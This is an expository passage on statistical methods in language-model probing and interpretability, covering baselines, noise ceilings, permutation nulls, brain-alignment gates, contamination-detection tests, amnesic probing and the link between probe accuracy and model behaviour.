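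Log-probability is only one baseline, and it is a single number, whereas the probe uses the 4,096 numbers in each of Llama 3.1 8B's activations and was trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples. A classifier trained directly on the same sentences might detect some of the errors by learning which short word sequences are common in English. Another useful baseline would be the same probe on a model with trained embeddings but random blocks, which would show how much of the probe's advantage over log-probability depends on trained blocks.

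Tests in other languages make a purely English shortcut less likely, since a list of common English word sequences would be of little use for judging Russian sentences. Wang and colleagues applied the probes to six other languages without retraining them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had a higher AUROC than log-probability in all six, by 0.12 in Russian and 0.09 in Swedish but only 0.03 in Chinese and Dutch. The probe was less accurate than log-probability at choosing between similar Dutch sentences (0.77 against 0.84).

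## Combining ceiling, baseline and null in one test

The simplest way to combine a ceiling with a baseline is to ask how much of the distance between them a probe covers:

combined score = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Garg's normalised scores have this form. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a probe distinguishes nouns from other words with 0.86 accuracy, and that labelling errors lower the ceiling to 0.90.

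| Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Probe's gain | Available range | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier on text features | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Same probe on an untrained network | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

If the wrong labels are random, the combined score is the share of the baseline's real errors that the probe avoids. With 10% of the labels wrong, a baseline with a measured accuracy of 0.80 has a true accuracy of 0.875, and a probe measured at 0.86 has a true accuracy of 0.95. The true error rate falls from 12.5% to 5%, a 60% reduction.

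The score looks more precise than it is. With 1,000 test items, an accuracy of 0.86 has a standard error of 0.011. The probe and the baseline face the same items, so the error in the gain depends on how often only one of them is right. Suppose only the probe is right on 6% of items and only the untrained network is right on 4%. Then

standard error of the gain = √((0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02²) / 1,000) = 0.010

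The gain of 0.02 has a 95% confidence interval of about zero to 0.04, and the combined score has an interval of about zero to 0.6. When the text classifier is the baseline, the interval for the combined score is about 0.4 to 0.8 if the two shares are 8% and 2%.

These intervals treat the ceiling as known. If it were 0.88 instead of 0.90, the score over the untrained network would rise from 0.33 to 0.50 without any change in the probe. The problem gets worse as the baseline approaches the ceiling, because the score is then a ratio of two small, uncertain numbers. Researchers who use such a score should also report the gain itself, with its interval.

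### Why log-losses subtract more cleanly

Accuracy depends only on which label the probe gives the highest probability, so it can stay the same when the probe gets new information. Suppose two clues each point to the correct one of two equally common labels 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A probe with one clue has an accuracy of 0.80. A probe with both is right when both clues are right (64% of items). When they disagree (32%), it has to guess and is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, the same as with one clue.

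Log-loss, the average of −log₂ p(correct label), does fall when the second clue is added, from 0.72 bits to 0.54, because the probe can be 94% confident when the clues agree.

Hewitt and colleagues show that when scores are log-losses, the difference between a probe and a baseline estimates a difference in usable information, while conditional probing estimates what the layer adds to the baseline. A difference between accuracies generally can't be interpreted in these ways.

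The combined score also works with log-loss if the lowest achievable loss replaces the ceiling. When 10% of binary labels are wrong at random and the text otherwise determines them, that minimum is 0.47 bits per label. However, log-loss penalizes overconfidence severely. An item whose correct label gets a probability of 0.001 adds about 10 bits to the total loss, so a badly calibrated probe can look worse than its accuracy suggests.

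### A series of gates for brain scores

Two single-author preprints from 2026 try to combine ceilings, baselines and nulls in one procedure. One is about brain scores and the other is about probes.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes a framework called L-PACT. It has four pass-or-fail gates instead of a ratio:

1. **Prediction.** The model's features must predict held-out brain responses better than nuisance features and better than the best of several "severe controls". These include random features with the same dimensions or autocorrelation, features shifted in time, and features from text with its words in a different order.
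2. **Pattern across the brain.** Some electrodes or sensors respond more alike than others. The model's scores across them must resemble the brain's own pattern more closely than any control's scores do.
3. **Removal.** Removing one property from the features, such as surprisal, must harm the prediction of matching targets more than that of other targets.
4. **Reliability.** The remaining effect must reach a set fraction of the agreement between brain recordings, which serves as the ceiling.

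A comparison must pass all four gates, survive the severe controls throughout and replicate across recordings. A high score on one gate can't make up for failing another.

Jia applied L-PACT to three datasets, Brain Treebank (electrodes inside the brains of people watching films), Podcast ECoG (electrodes in people listening to a podcast) and MEG-MASC (magnetic recordings of people listening to stories). The six language models ranged from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B. All 146 integrated comparisons failed every gate, and Jia classified them all as explained by controls.

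Looser rules would have produced many positive results. Of 414 predictive comparisons, 196 beat the nuisance features, and 1,224 of 2,304 comparisons of patterns across the brain had a positive raw similarity.

To show that L-PACT could produce a positive result, Jia generated artificial brain responses from a hidden signal and built the same signal into artificial model features. This signal passed all four gates, and its predictive score of 0.987 was 0.894 above the best control. Jia also used brain recordings in place of a language model. In Brain Treebank, patterns from one run matched those from another well enough to pass the second gate on all nine summary measures.

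### Strict or insensitive?

When no real model passes, either the models lack what the gates require or the gates can't detect it in these data. The implanted signal was too strong to help much in deciding between these possibilities. It scored 0.987, whereas in the data for the removal gate the intact language models averaged 0.021 in Brain Treebank, −0.0001 in MEG-MASC and −0.014 in Podcast ECoG. Detecting the implanted signal shows that the code works, but not that it would detect a realistic effect.

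The models also failed at ordinary prediction, even before the severe controls were applied. Only 35 of 138 raw correlations were positive, although noise alone should make about half of them positive. The recordings do contain predictable signal. *Estimating Brain Activity with High Spatial and Temporal Resolution* (2025) tested a different encoding model on Podcast ECoG and found significant correlations at 916 of 1,268 electrodes. That makes the near-zero raw scores look more like a weakness of the analysis than a fact about the brain, though it doesn't show that a language model would beat L-PACT's controls.

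When Jia compared different people's brains in Podcast ECoG, none of the nine summary measures passed the second gate either. Because one human brain didn't pass as a model of another, the gate is a poor test of a language model.

Comparing a model with the best of many controls also puts the model at a disadvantage. If eight controls and a model are equally good and their scores have independent errors of the same size, the best control will score on average 1.4 standard deviations above the true value, and the model will have only a one-in-nine chance of scoring highest. When Jia replaced the best control with the average of the top three, 25 of the 414 predictive comparisons and 435 of the 2,304 pattern comparisons passed, but there was still no integrated pass.

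Some controls also contain information about language. Features from reordered text still carry information about the words, and features from another layer of the same model may be nearly as good as those from the chosen layer. If the chosen layer's features predicted worse than these controls, that would show that word order or the choice of layer doesn't matter much for the prediction. This is a far weaker conclusion than that the model has nothing in common with the brain.

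Requiring a result to pass every gate reduces sensitivity further. A real effect with an 80% chance of passing each of six independent gates would pass all six only 26% of the time. But this loss of sensitivity can't explain Jia's result, since no comparison passed even the predictive gate.

The 146 comparisons also provide weaker evidence than 146 independent ones would, because 134 come from MEG-MASC and many share the same recordings. The requirements for complete data left each dataset with only one independent unit for estimating uncertainty in the language models' results. The bootstrap intervals for these results therefore have zero width, which Jia acknowledges reflects limited coverage, not precision.

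A follow-up by the same author, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026), analysed eight models on the same three datasets. Of 432 comparisons, 67 passed the predictive test with controls: 38 in Brain Treebank, 29 in Podcast ECoG and none in MEG-MASC. The earlier count of zero was therefore not a stable property of these datasets.

However, the new passes are weak evidence for the models. For a typical passing comparison in Podcast ECoG, the model's average advantage over the controls was positive in only one of the eight participants. Averaged over participants, the models scored below the best control in all three datasets, by 0.044 to 0.067. Their raw correlations averaged 0.006 or less. Averaging over all eligible electrodes, including those that don't respond to language, may have hidden local effects.

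The follow-up also implanted signals of different strengths in artificial data, measuring strength as the coefficient on a hidden feature with a variance of 1. At a strength of 1.49, the full set of tests detected the signal 80% of the time. Jia warns that this scale doesn't correspond to real neural effects. If the added noise also had a variance of 1, a signal of that strength would account for 69% of the variance in the response. By comparison, Schrimpf and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 10% of the variance for reading passages.

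The gates are strict by design, but on this evidence they are also insensitive, so the failures are little help in judging whether language models resemble brains. A better check would add a known signal to the real recordings, strong enough to raise the correlation by perhaps 0.05, and count how often the signal passes the gates.

The derived tables and analysis code for *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* are in an online repository, so anyone with access can recompute the gates with different thresholds. They could also check how many predictive comparisons beat the nuisance features alone, since the paper gives 196 in one table and 243 in another for what appears to be the same count. The repository doesn't include the raw recordings, so checking whether the preprocessing caused the near-zero scores would require getting the recordings from the original providers.

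### Classifiers that never see the model

The other preprint is about detecting whether a language model was trained on a benchmark's questions, which would inflate its test results. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish the model's activations for suspect questions from those for questions it was never trained on. But if the two sets of questions also differ in wording or style, the probe can succeed by detecting those differences alone.

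This problem is common in membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight datasets used to test such methods. They built "blind" classifiers that use only the text or image captions and never query the model. On all eight datasets, a blind classifier beat the best published result from a method with model access.

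In the WikiMIA dataset, the training texts come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the other texts come from pages about events after the start of 2023. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the other texts, a classifier that counts words identified 94.7% of the training texts, while the best published method identified 43.2%. Checking whether a text mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%.

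Choosing texts from closer dates helps but doesn't remove the problem. One dataset compares research papers posted in February 2023 with those posted in March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a formatting command for a conference with a March deadline. Another dataset uses image captions selected to be hard to tell apart on average. The blind classifier still identified 8.9% of the training examples at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best published method.

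These results show that a high score on these datasets is not evidence of memory, because the score could come from differences in the text. The published methods may still detect some memory. In probing terms, the blind classifier is a baseline that uses text features, and here it can account for the entire result.

### Excess separability, step by step

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) designed a probing test that tries to avoid this problem. The test starts with a reference set of questions that the model hasn't seen and that are exchangeable with the suspect ones, meaning nobody could tell from the text alone which set a question belongs to. The surest way to get such a set is to split a pool of questions at random before training and put only one half in the training data. Researchers can also commission a matching set of new questions, or use a held-out part of the same text collection.

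To check the match, Braun trains a classifier on character sequences, simple counts such as length, likelihoods from a separate model, and the tested model's token embeddings. This classifier is almost blind because the embeddings contain nothing computed from context. Its accuracy on WikiMIA was about 0.86, so the procedure returns no verdict. On two parts of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, it scored between 0.49 and 0.52, close to chance.

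If the sets match, Braun trains a ridge probe on every layer to tell them apart. Braun takes the activations from the end of the question, before the answer, because a probe trained on activations from the answer might detect only that the question is easy for the model.

Subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's can also mislead. In simulations with no memory to detect, this produced false positives 3% of the time when the text classifier had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The larger classifier had more weights to estimate from the same data, so it was less accurate and the probe's apparent advantage was greater.

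Braun therefore tests how accuracy changes with depth, using layer weights w that sum to zero. With three layers and weights of −1, 0 and 1, accuracies of 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 give a contrast of 0.04. Subtracting the same baseline from every layer wouldn't change the contrast.

But accuracy can change with depth even if the model remembers nothing, because some layers may make differences between texts easier to extract. Braun estimates this effect with a placebo baseline. Half of the reference set serves as the comparison for the suspect questions. The procedure divides the other half into two groups that differ on a surface feature, choosing a division that the probe can separate about as well at the embedding layer as it can the real sets. The model has seen neither group, so any change in accuracy with depth must come from the text. The test statistic is

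T = Σ w × (accuracy on the real sets − accuracy on the placebo groups)

where the sum runs over layers. If the placebo accuracies in the example were 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55, their contrast would be 0.03 and T would be 0.01.

In one simulation where differences between texts became 50% easier to detect with depth, the test gave false positives 72% of the time without the placebo and 5% with it. The reference set has to be twice as large as the suspect set so that the real and placebo comparisons use the same number of questions. In another simulation, halving the placebo's size raised the false-positive rate from 7% to 22%.

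The final step is a permutation test that shuffles the labels and refits the probe each time. Resampling the questions while keeping the fitted probe would ignore the luck involved in training it, and gave false positives up to 9% of the time in simulations, compared with about 2% for the permutation test. Refitting is cheap because a ridge probe's predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels:

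predictions = Π × labels

The matrix Π depends on the activations and the cross-validation split, but not on the labels. After computing it once, Braun could run 2,000 shuffles in 2.4 seconds for one layer. Refitting the probe for each shuffle would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours.

### A correction noisier than the null

On real models, the placebo accuracies varied with depth by up to 29 percentage points for WikiMIA but by 3 to 4 points for the Pile. Braun reports a correlation of 0.87 between this variation and how well the text classifier separates the sets. That figure comes from six audits, four on the Pile and two on WikiMIA, so it mostly reflects the difference between the two sources. The results of all four Pile audits were far from significant.

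The most informative test used models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. They had added a random subset of questions from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, to the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Because the subset was random, the remaining questions form an exchangeable reference set. Braun tested versions of the model trained on 7 or 50 copies of each added question, and gave the probe either the full record or only the question.

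| Copies | Text given to the probe | T | p, baseline treated as known | Baseline SD / null SD | p, baseline error included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Full record | 0.0035 | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.0049 | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0108 | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | −0.0046 | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

One result, with p = 0.0075, is doubtful evidence of a detection, although it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests (4 × 0.0075 = 0.03). It came from the model with 7 copies, when 50 copies should leave a stronger trace, and the shorter text gave a negative T for the same questions.

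The cause was the placebo baseline, which corrects for differences between texts. The baseline depends partly on a random split of the reference set, but the permutation test had treated it as a known number. When Braun repeated the estimate with eight random splits, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution used to judge the result.

To include this error, Braun adds a random draw from a normal distribution to each shuffled score, with a standard deviation equal to the baseline's. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the null grows by a factor of

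√(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65

and T would have to be about 1.65 times as far from the null's average to be equally significant. The p-value rises from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

Even 0.0745 is uncertain, because a standard deviation estimated from eight splits has an error of roughly 27%. If the null is close to normal, the p-value could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.10. The baseline and the main comparison also share some reference questions, so their errors may not be independent. Braun treats results this close to the threshold as unresolved.

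The problem didn't appear in the simulations because their surface feature closely tracked the real differences between texts. In real text the feature is only a rough proxy for those differences, so different splits produce very different baselines. Averaging over many splits should reduce this noise, but not the part that comes from the limited set of reference questions.

None of the four tests found contamination, but the model's activations may still carry some trace of the repeated questions. In simulations, the original test reached 80% power only when accuracy changed by about one to two percentage points between the embedding layer and the best layer, and the wider null makes the test less sensitive.

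The same adjustment applies to every estimated baseline. In the noun example, the probe beat an untrained network by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.010. If accuracy also varied between random networks with a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard error would rise to √(0.010² + 0.010²) = 0.014, and the confidence interval would clearly include zero. Averaging over 20 random networks would bring the standard error back to almost 0.010.

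Braun's work is easier to check than L-PACT. The code is public, and the simulations run in about ten minutes on a laptop without a language model. The Pythia models and the contaminated models are public too, so anyone could rerun the PIQA tests with several hundred placebo splits instead of eight.

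## From decodable information to concepts a model uses

If a probe for past tense beats every baseline and comes close to its noise ceiling, tense is decodable from the network's activations. Saying that the model represents tense normally implies three further things. The signal must be about tense itself and not about something that often accompanies it, such as the word "yesterday". The network's later computation must use the signal. The signal must also affect the model's behaviour, for example by making "was" more likely than "is" as the next word.

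Showing that a signal is specific to one concept and showing that the network uses it require separate evidence. A network could have a signal that tracks only tense and never use it, or it could rely on a signal that mixes tense with the style of news reports.

### One concept or several

To test whether a signal is specific to one concept, researchers need texts labelled for several. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a grammar to generate sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Linear probes on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, accurately detected the concept they were trained on and were at chance on the others. The study also correlated pairs of concepts in the training sentences, such as science and positive sentiment. The probes got worse once the correlation passed about 0.5, so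 a probe's specificity depends partly on its training text.

They then tested whether they could change one concept without changing the rest. For this they used sparse autoencoders, most of whose features tracked a single concept. They set the feature that best tracked a concept to five times its highest value in the training data, let the network continue, and used probes on the last layer to measure the effect on every concept. Their score for a feature is

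(change in the target concept) / (sum of the changes in all other concepts)

where each change is the absolute shift in a concept's log-odds. If the log-odds of "science" rise by 2 and those of seven unrelated labels each shift by 0.5, the score is 2/3.5 = 0.57. The average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects together were usually larger than the intended effect.

The sum makes the side effects look somewhat worse than they are, since in the example the intended effect is four times as large as any single side effect. Five times the highest normal value is also a very strong intervention, and a weaker one might have had fewer side effects. Still, nothing in the correlations between features and concepts had suggested side effects on this scale. Interactions between features can't explain them either, because when Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the effect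 was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, applied a similar test to models' ratings of their own states. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight chat models. After every reply in 100 conversations, they asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9. If that rating is specific, it should track the wellbeing probe more closely than the other three. Ratings tracked their own probe best in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and concept, compared with 8 expected by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. The ratings were still somewhat specific, because on average they tracked their own probes more closely than probes shuffled among the concepts (p = 0.013).

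Martorell and Bianchi blame the ratings rather than the probes, which had passed separate checks. The researchers pushed activations along a probe's direction, and another model could usually tell which reply expressed more of the concept (median accuracy 82%). The probes were also not copies of one another, and the similarity of their scores explained only about 11% of the variation in how strongly ratings tracked the wrong probe. But the checks compared the two ends of one scale, such as sad and happy. They don't show that a push towards "happy" leaves interest unchanged, so the probes may be part of the problem.

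Pushing activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. In two of the models, the researchers also tried 20 random directions of the same length. The probe's direction had a larger effect than any of the 20 in only four of eight cases. Steering effects should therefore be compared with a null distribution, just as probe accuracies should.

### Properties a network doesn't need

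A network can contain a specific signal that doesn't help with the task it was trained on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one type of recurrent network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had been trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, where chance is 50%. The results for singular and plural nouns were similar.

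Most of the information came from the GloVe word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which were still above chance and nearly equal. In an artificial task, networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance. It did less well on networks with smaller activations, although those networks solved the task equally well.

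The automatic method for finding tense agreed with the probing dataset's labels for only 89% of sentences, so some present-tense pairs probably got into the past-tense data. These experiments show that we can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether a model uses the information the probe finds. They don't show that language models are full of useless information, because the task was much narrower than a language model's. A model that has to predict every kind of word has some use for almost any property of language.

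### Deleting what the probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed deleting the information and seeing whether the model gets worse. They trained a linear classifier for a property on BERT's last layer and removed the direction w that it relied on from each activation h:

h′ = h − w × (w·h) / (w·w)

The new activation has no component along w, so that classifier can no longer detect the property. Another classifier may find it along a different direction, so they repeated the procedure until a new classifier beat always guessing the most common label by no more than about one point. BERT then predicted words from the remaining activations.

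The table shows the accuracy of its predictions, which was about 94% before any deletion. The last column shows the accuracy for a control that deletes the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction, property deleted (%) | Word prediction, random directions deleted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
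| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start and end of phrases quite well, but deleting this information did not harm the model. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

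The 94% is high because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7%. Removing the directions that encode phrase ends then lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. Phrase boundaries may therefore help BERT a little when the word is hidden, and the claim that it doesn't use them holds only for the easier task.

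The method also deleted far too much, removing up to 738 directions for dependency types from BERT activations that have only 768 coordinates. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random deletions did more damage than targeted ones for two of three properties. For dependency types, accuracy fell to 4.7% after random deletion and 8.7% after targeted deletion. They conclude that the original method can't establish a link between these properties and word prediction. But random deletion was bound to do more damage for dependency types, because the rerun removed 779 directions, and that many random directions cover the whole space and leave nothing to predict from. The targeted directions overlapped, so they left a little of the activation intact.

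Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried two gentler methods that delete one direction per label. Mean projection uses the difference between the average activation for a label and the average for all other labels. LEACE provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the property. The table shows word prediction accuracy after each deletion.

| Property | Original method (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
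| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of grammatical dependency | 8.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

Most of the original loss in accuracy was therefore a side effect of the deletion, but some remained. Deleting the same number of random directions now left accuracy at about 94%, so BERT's word prediction seems to depend on these properties or on something closely tied to them.

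A dozen random directions out of 768 account for very little of an activation's variance, however, so they are an easy baseline to beat. A stricter control would delete directions that encode an unrelated property and account for as much variance as the part-of-speech directions. The pattern of errors is more convincing than the average accuracy. Deleting the 12 part-of-speech tags with either gentle method cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 88% to 21% and left accuracy on verbs unchanged, although the sample seems to have been small.

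As in the brain studies, deleting a property also removes whatever correlates with it. To check for this, both teams gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final prediction step. After the gentle deletions, accuracy rose to about 97%. The labels can therefore make up for the loss, but the deletion may still have removed other information, because the labels themselves help the model predict the word. Adding them improved BERT's predictions by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been deleted.

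### How sensitive the training loss is to a concept

Researchers can also look for use without deleting anything. A language model learns by reducing its log-loss on the next token. The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation shows how much the loss would change if the activation moved slightly in each direction. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measure how much of this sensitivity lies in the subspace that a probe for a concept uses:

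share = (squared length of the gradients inside the subspace) / (their total squared length)

A random subspace with k of the activation's d dimensions would have a share of k/d on average. The measure, called Concept Energy, compares the concept's share with this baseline and then subtracts the same quantity for a control task with random labels:

Concept Energy = log₂(share / (k/d)) − log₂(control share / (k/d))

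If a probe uses 10 of 1,000 dimensions, a random subspace of that size has a share of 1%. If the concept's share is 8% and the control task's is 2%, the two terms are 3 and 1, and the Concept Energy is 2. The loss is then four times as sensitive to the concept's subspace as to the control task's subspace, which is good for memorising words.

The researchers calculated this measure for 12 properties at 19 points during the training of two Pythia models. From step 64 onwards, the measure was positive in 90% of the combinations of layer and training step in the larger model and 87% in the smaller one. For parts of speech in the larger model, it peaked early and then fell, while the probe's selectivity stayed high. Probing only the finished network would not have revealed this change.

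Concept Energy first peaked before selectivity rose most steeply for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. This order is not very robust. Using the highest peak instead of the first lowers the counts to 8 and 7, and using the point at which half of the total had accumulated lowers them to 4 in both models.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept, partly because the loss can be very sensitive to a direction along which the activations hardly vary. If the gradient along a direction is 10 but the activations typically vary by 0.01, that variation changes the loss by only about 0.1. With a gradient of 1 and a variation of 1, the loss changes by about 1.

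### Syntax probes and grammatical behaviour

If syntax probes measure what a model relies on to judge grammar, models with better probe scores should tend to judge grammar better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear probe to reconstruct the grammatical links in a sentence, such as the one between a verb and its subject. They compared the share of links the probes got right with the model's accuracy on BLiMP, which is how often the model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

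None of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy, and none explained more than about 5% of the variance between models. For the best-known probe, an extra 10 percentage points of correct links was associated with a BLiMP score 1.3 points higher. The p-value of 0.117 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 3 points, so the data rule out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

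BLiMP divides its pairs into 13 grammatical phenomena. After correction for multiple testing, only anaphor agreement (such as choosing "herself" rather than "himself") showed a significant correlation, and only with two of the probes. A control probe that had no information about sentence structure, and only recovered distances between GloVe vectors, also predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular word forms. One significant correlation out of 13 is therefore weak evidence.

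Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probe with the model on individual sentences. To choose between "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates", a model should need the link between "guests" and the verb. In three of four difficult kinds of sentence, the probe finding the critical link and the model choosing correctly either both happened or both failed to happen only 40 to 60% of the time in most models. This is about what we would expect if the two were unrelated. For example, if the probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model gets 70% of the pairs right, by chance both would succeed 42% of the time and both would fail 12% of the time, so they would match 54% of the time.

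These results are good evidence against using a syntax probe to rank models by their grammar, but they don't show that the models don't use syntax. Overall BLiMP accuracy varied only from about 78 to 86%, so all 32 models may have as much syntactic information as most of the sentences require and differ for other reasons, such as how word frequency affects their probabilities. The sentence-level results are harder to explain this way, but even there a model might get the verb right using something simpler than the full set of links the probes test for.

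### Two pathways for one result

Interventions can also mislead when used to settle such questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network whose input, X, is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
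| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who deletes only A will see no change in the output and may conclude that the network doesn't use A. Deleting only B could lead to the same conclusion about B. Yet when either one is deleted, the other explains the output completely. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because either cause would have been enough without the other. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to choose between A and B, since the two explanations are equally simple.

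Setting A to 1 when X is 0 does change the output, which shows that A matters. The same test on B shows that B matters too, so the full explanation needs both. We know which intervention to try in this example, but in a large network the backup pathway may be anywhere and may become active only in some contexts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence instead of choosing one.

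A deletion without effect is thus poor evidence that a model doesn't use a concept. BERT might use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, or still encode them in a form that no linear classifier can find. An intervention that has an effect is better evidence that the model uses the concept, but it can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Strong steering makes this more likely because it produces activations that no ordinary text would. Some causal methods find plausible mechanisms in networks with random weights, so they need the untrained-network baseline as much as probes do.

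### What researchers can do to a network but not to a brain

Neuroscientists also need to distinguish information that is present from information that is used, and they have fewer ways to do so. An encoding model can show that tense helps predict a voxel's response, but not that the person's understanding depends on that response. When researchers removed properties such as tense to explain brain scores, they changed the language model's activations, not the listeners' brains. Strokes damage brain tissue and surgeons can stimulate it, but neither can remove only tense.

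Interpretability researchers can run a network twice on the same sentence, changing a single direction the second time, so any difference beyond rounding error comes from that change. They can then undo the change and repeat the test on thousands of sentences. They can also train a new network on data in which the property is useless, as Ravichander and colleagues did. Nobody can do the equivalent with a human brain, since it would require, for example, raising a child only on sentences in the past tense.

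A claim about a network can therefore meet a higher standard than a good encoding result with a noise ceiling and nuisance baselines. For tense, researchers could replace the past-tense signal in an activation with the present-tense one and check whether the model switches from "was" to "is". The text's sentiment and topic should stay the same, and equally large changes along directions for other concepts should affect the verb much less. None of the studies above combines all these checks. Mueller and colleagues measured side effects on other concepts, but with probes on the last layer instead of the model's text. Elazar and colleagues measured the model's predictions, but compared each deletion only with random directions. Agarwal and colleagues measured grammatical behaviour without changing any activations.
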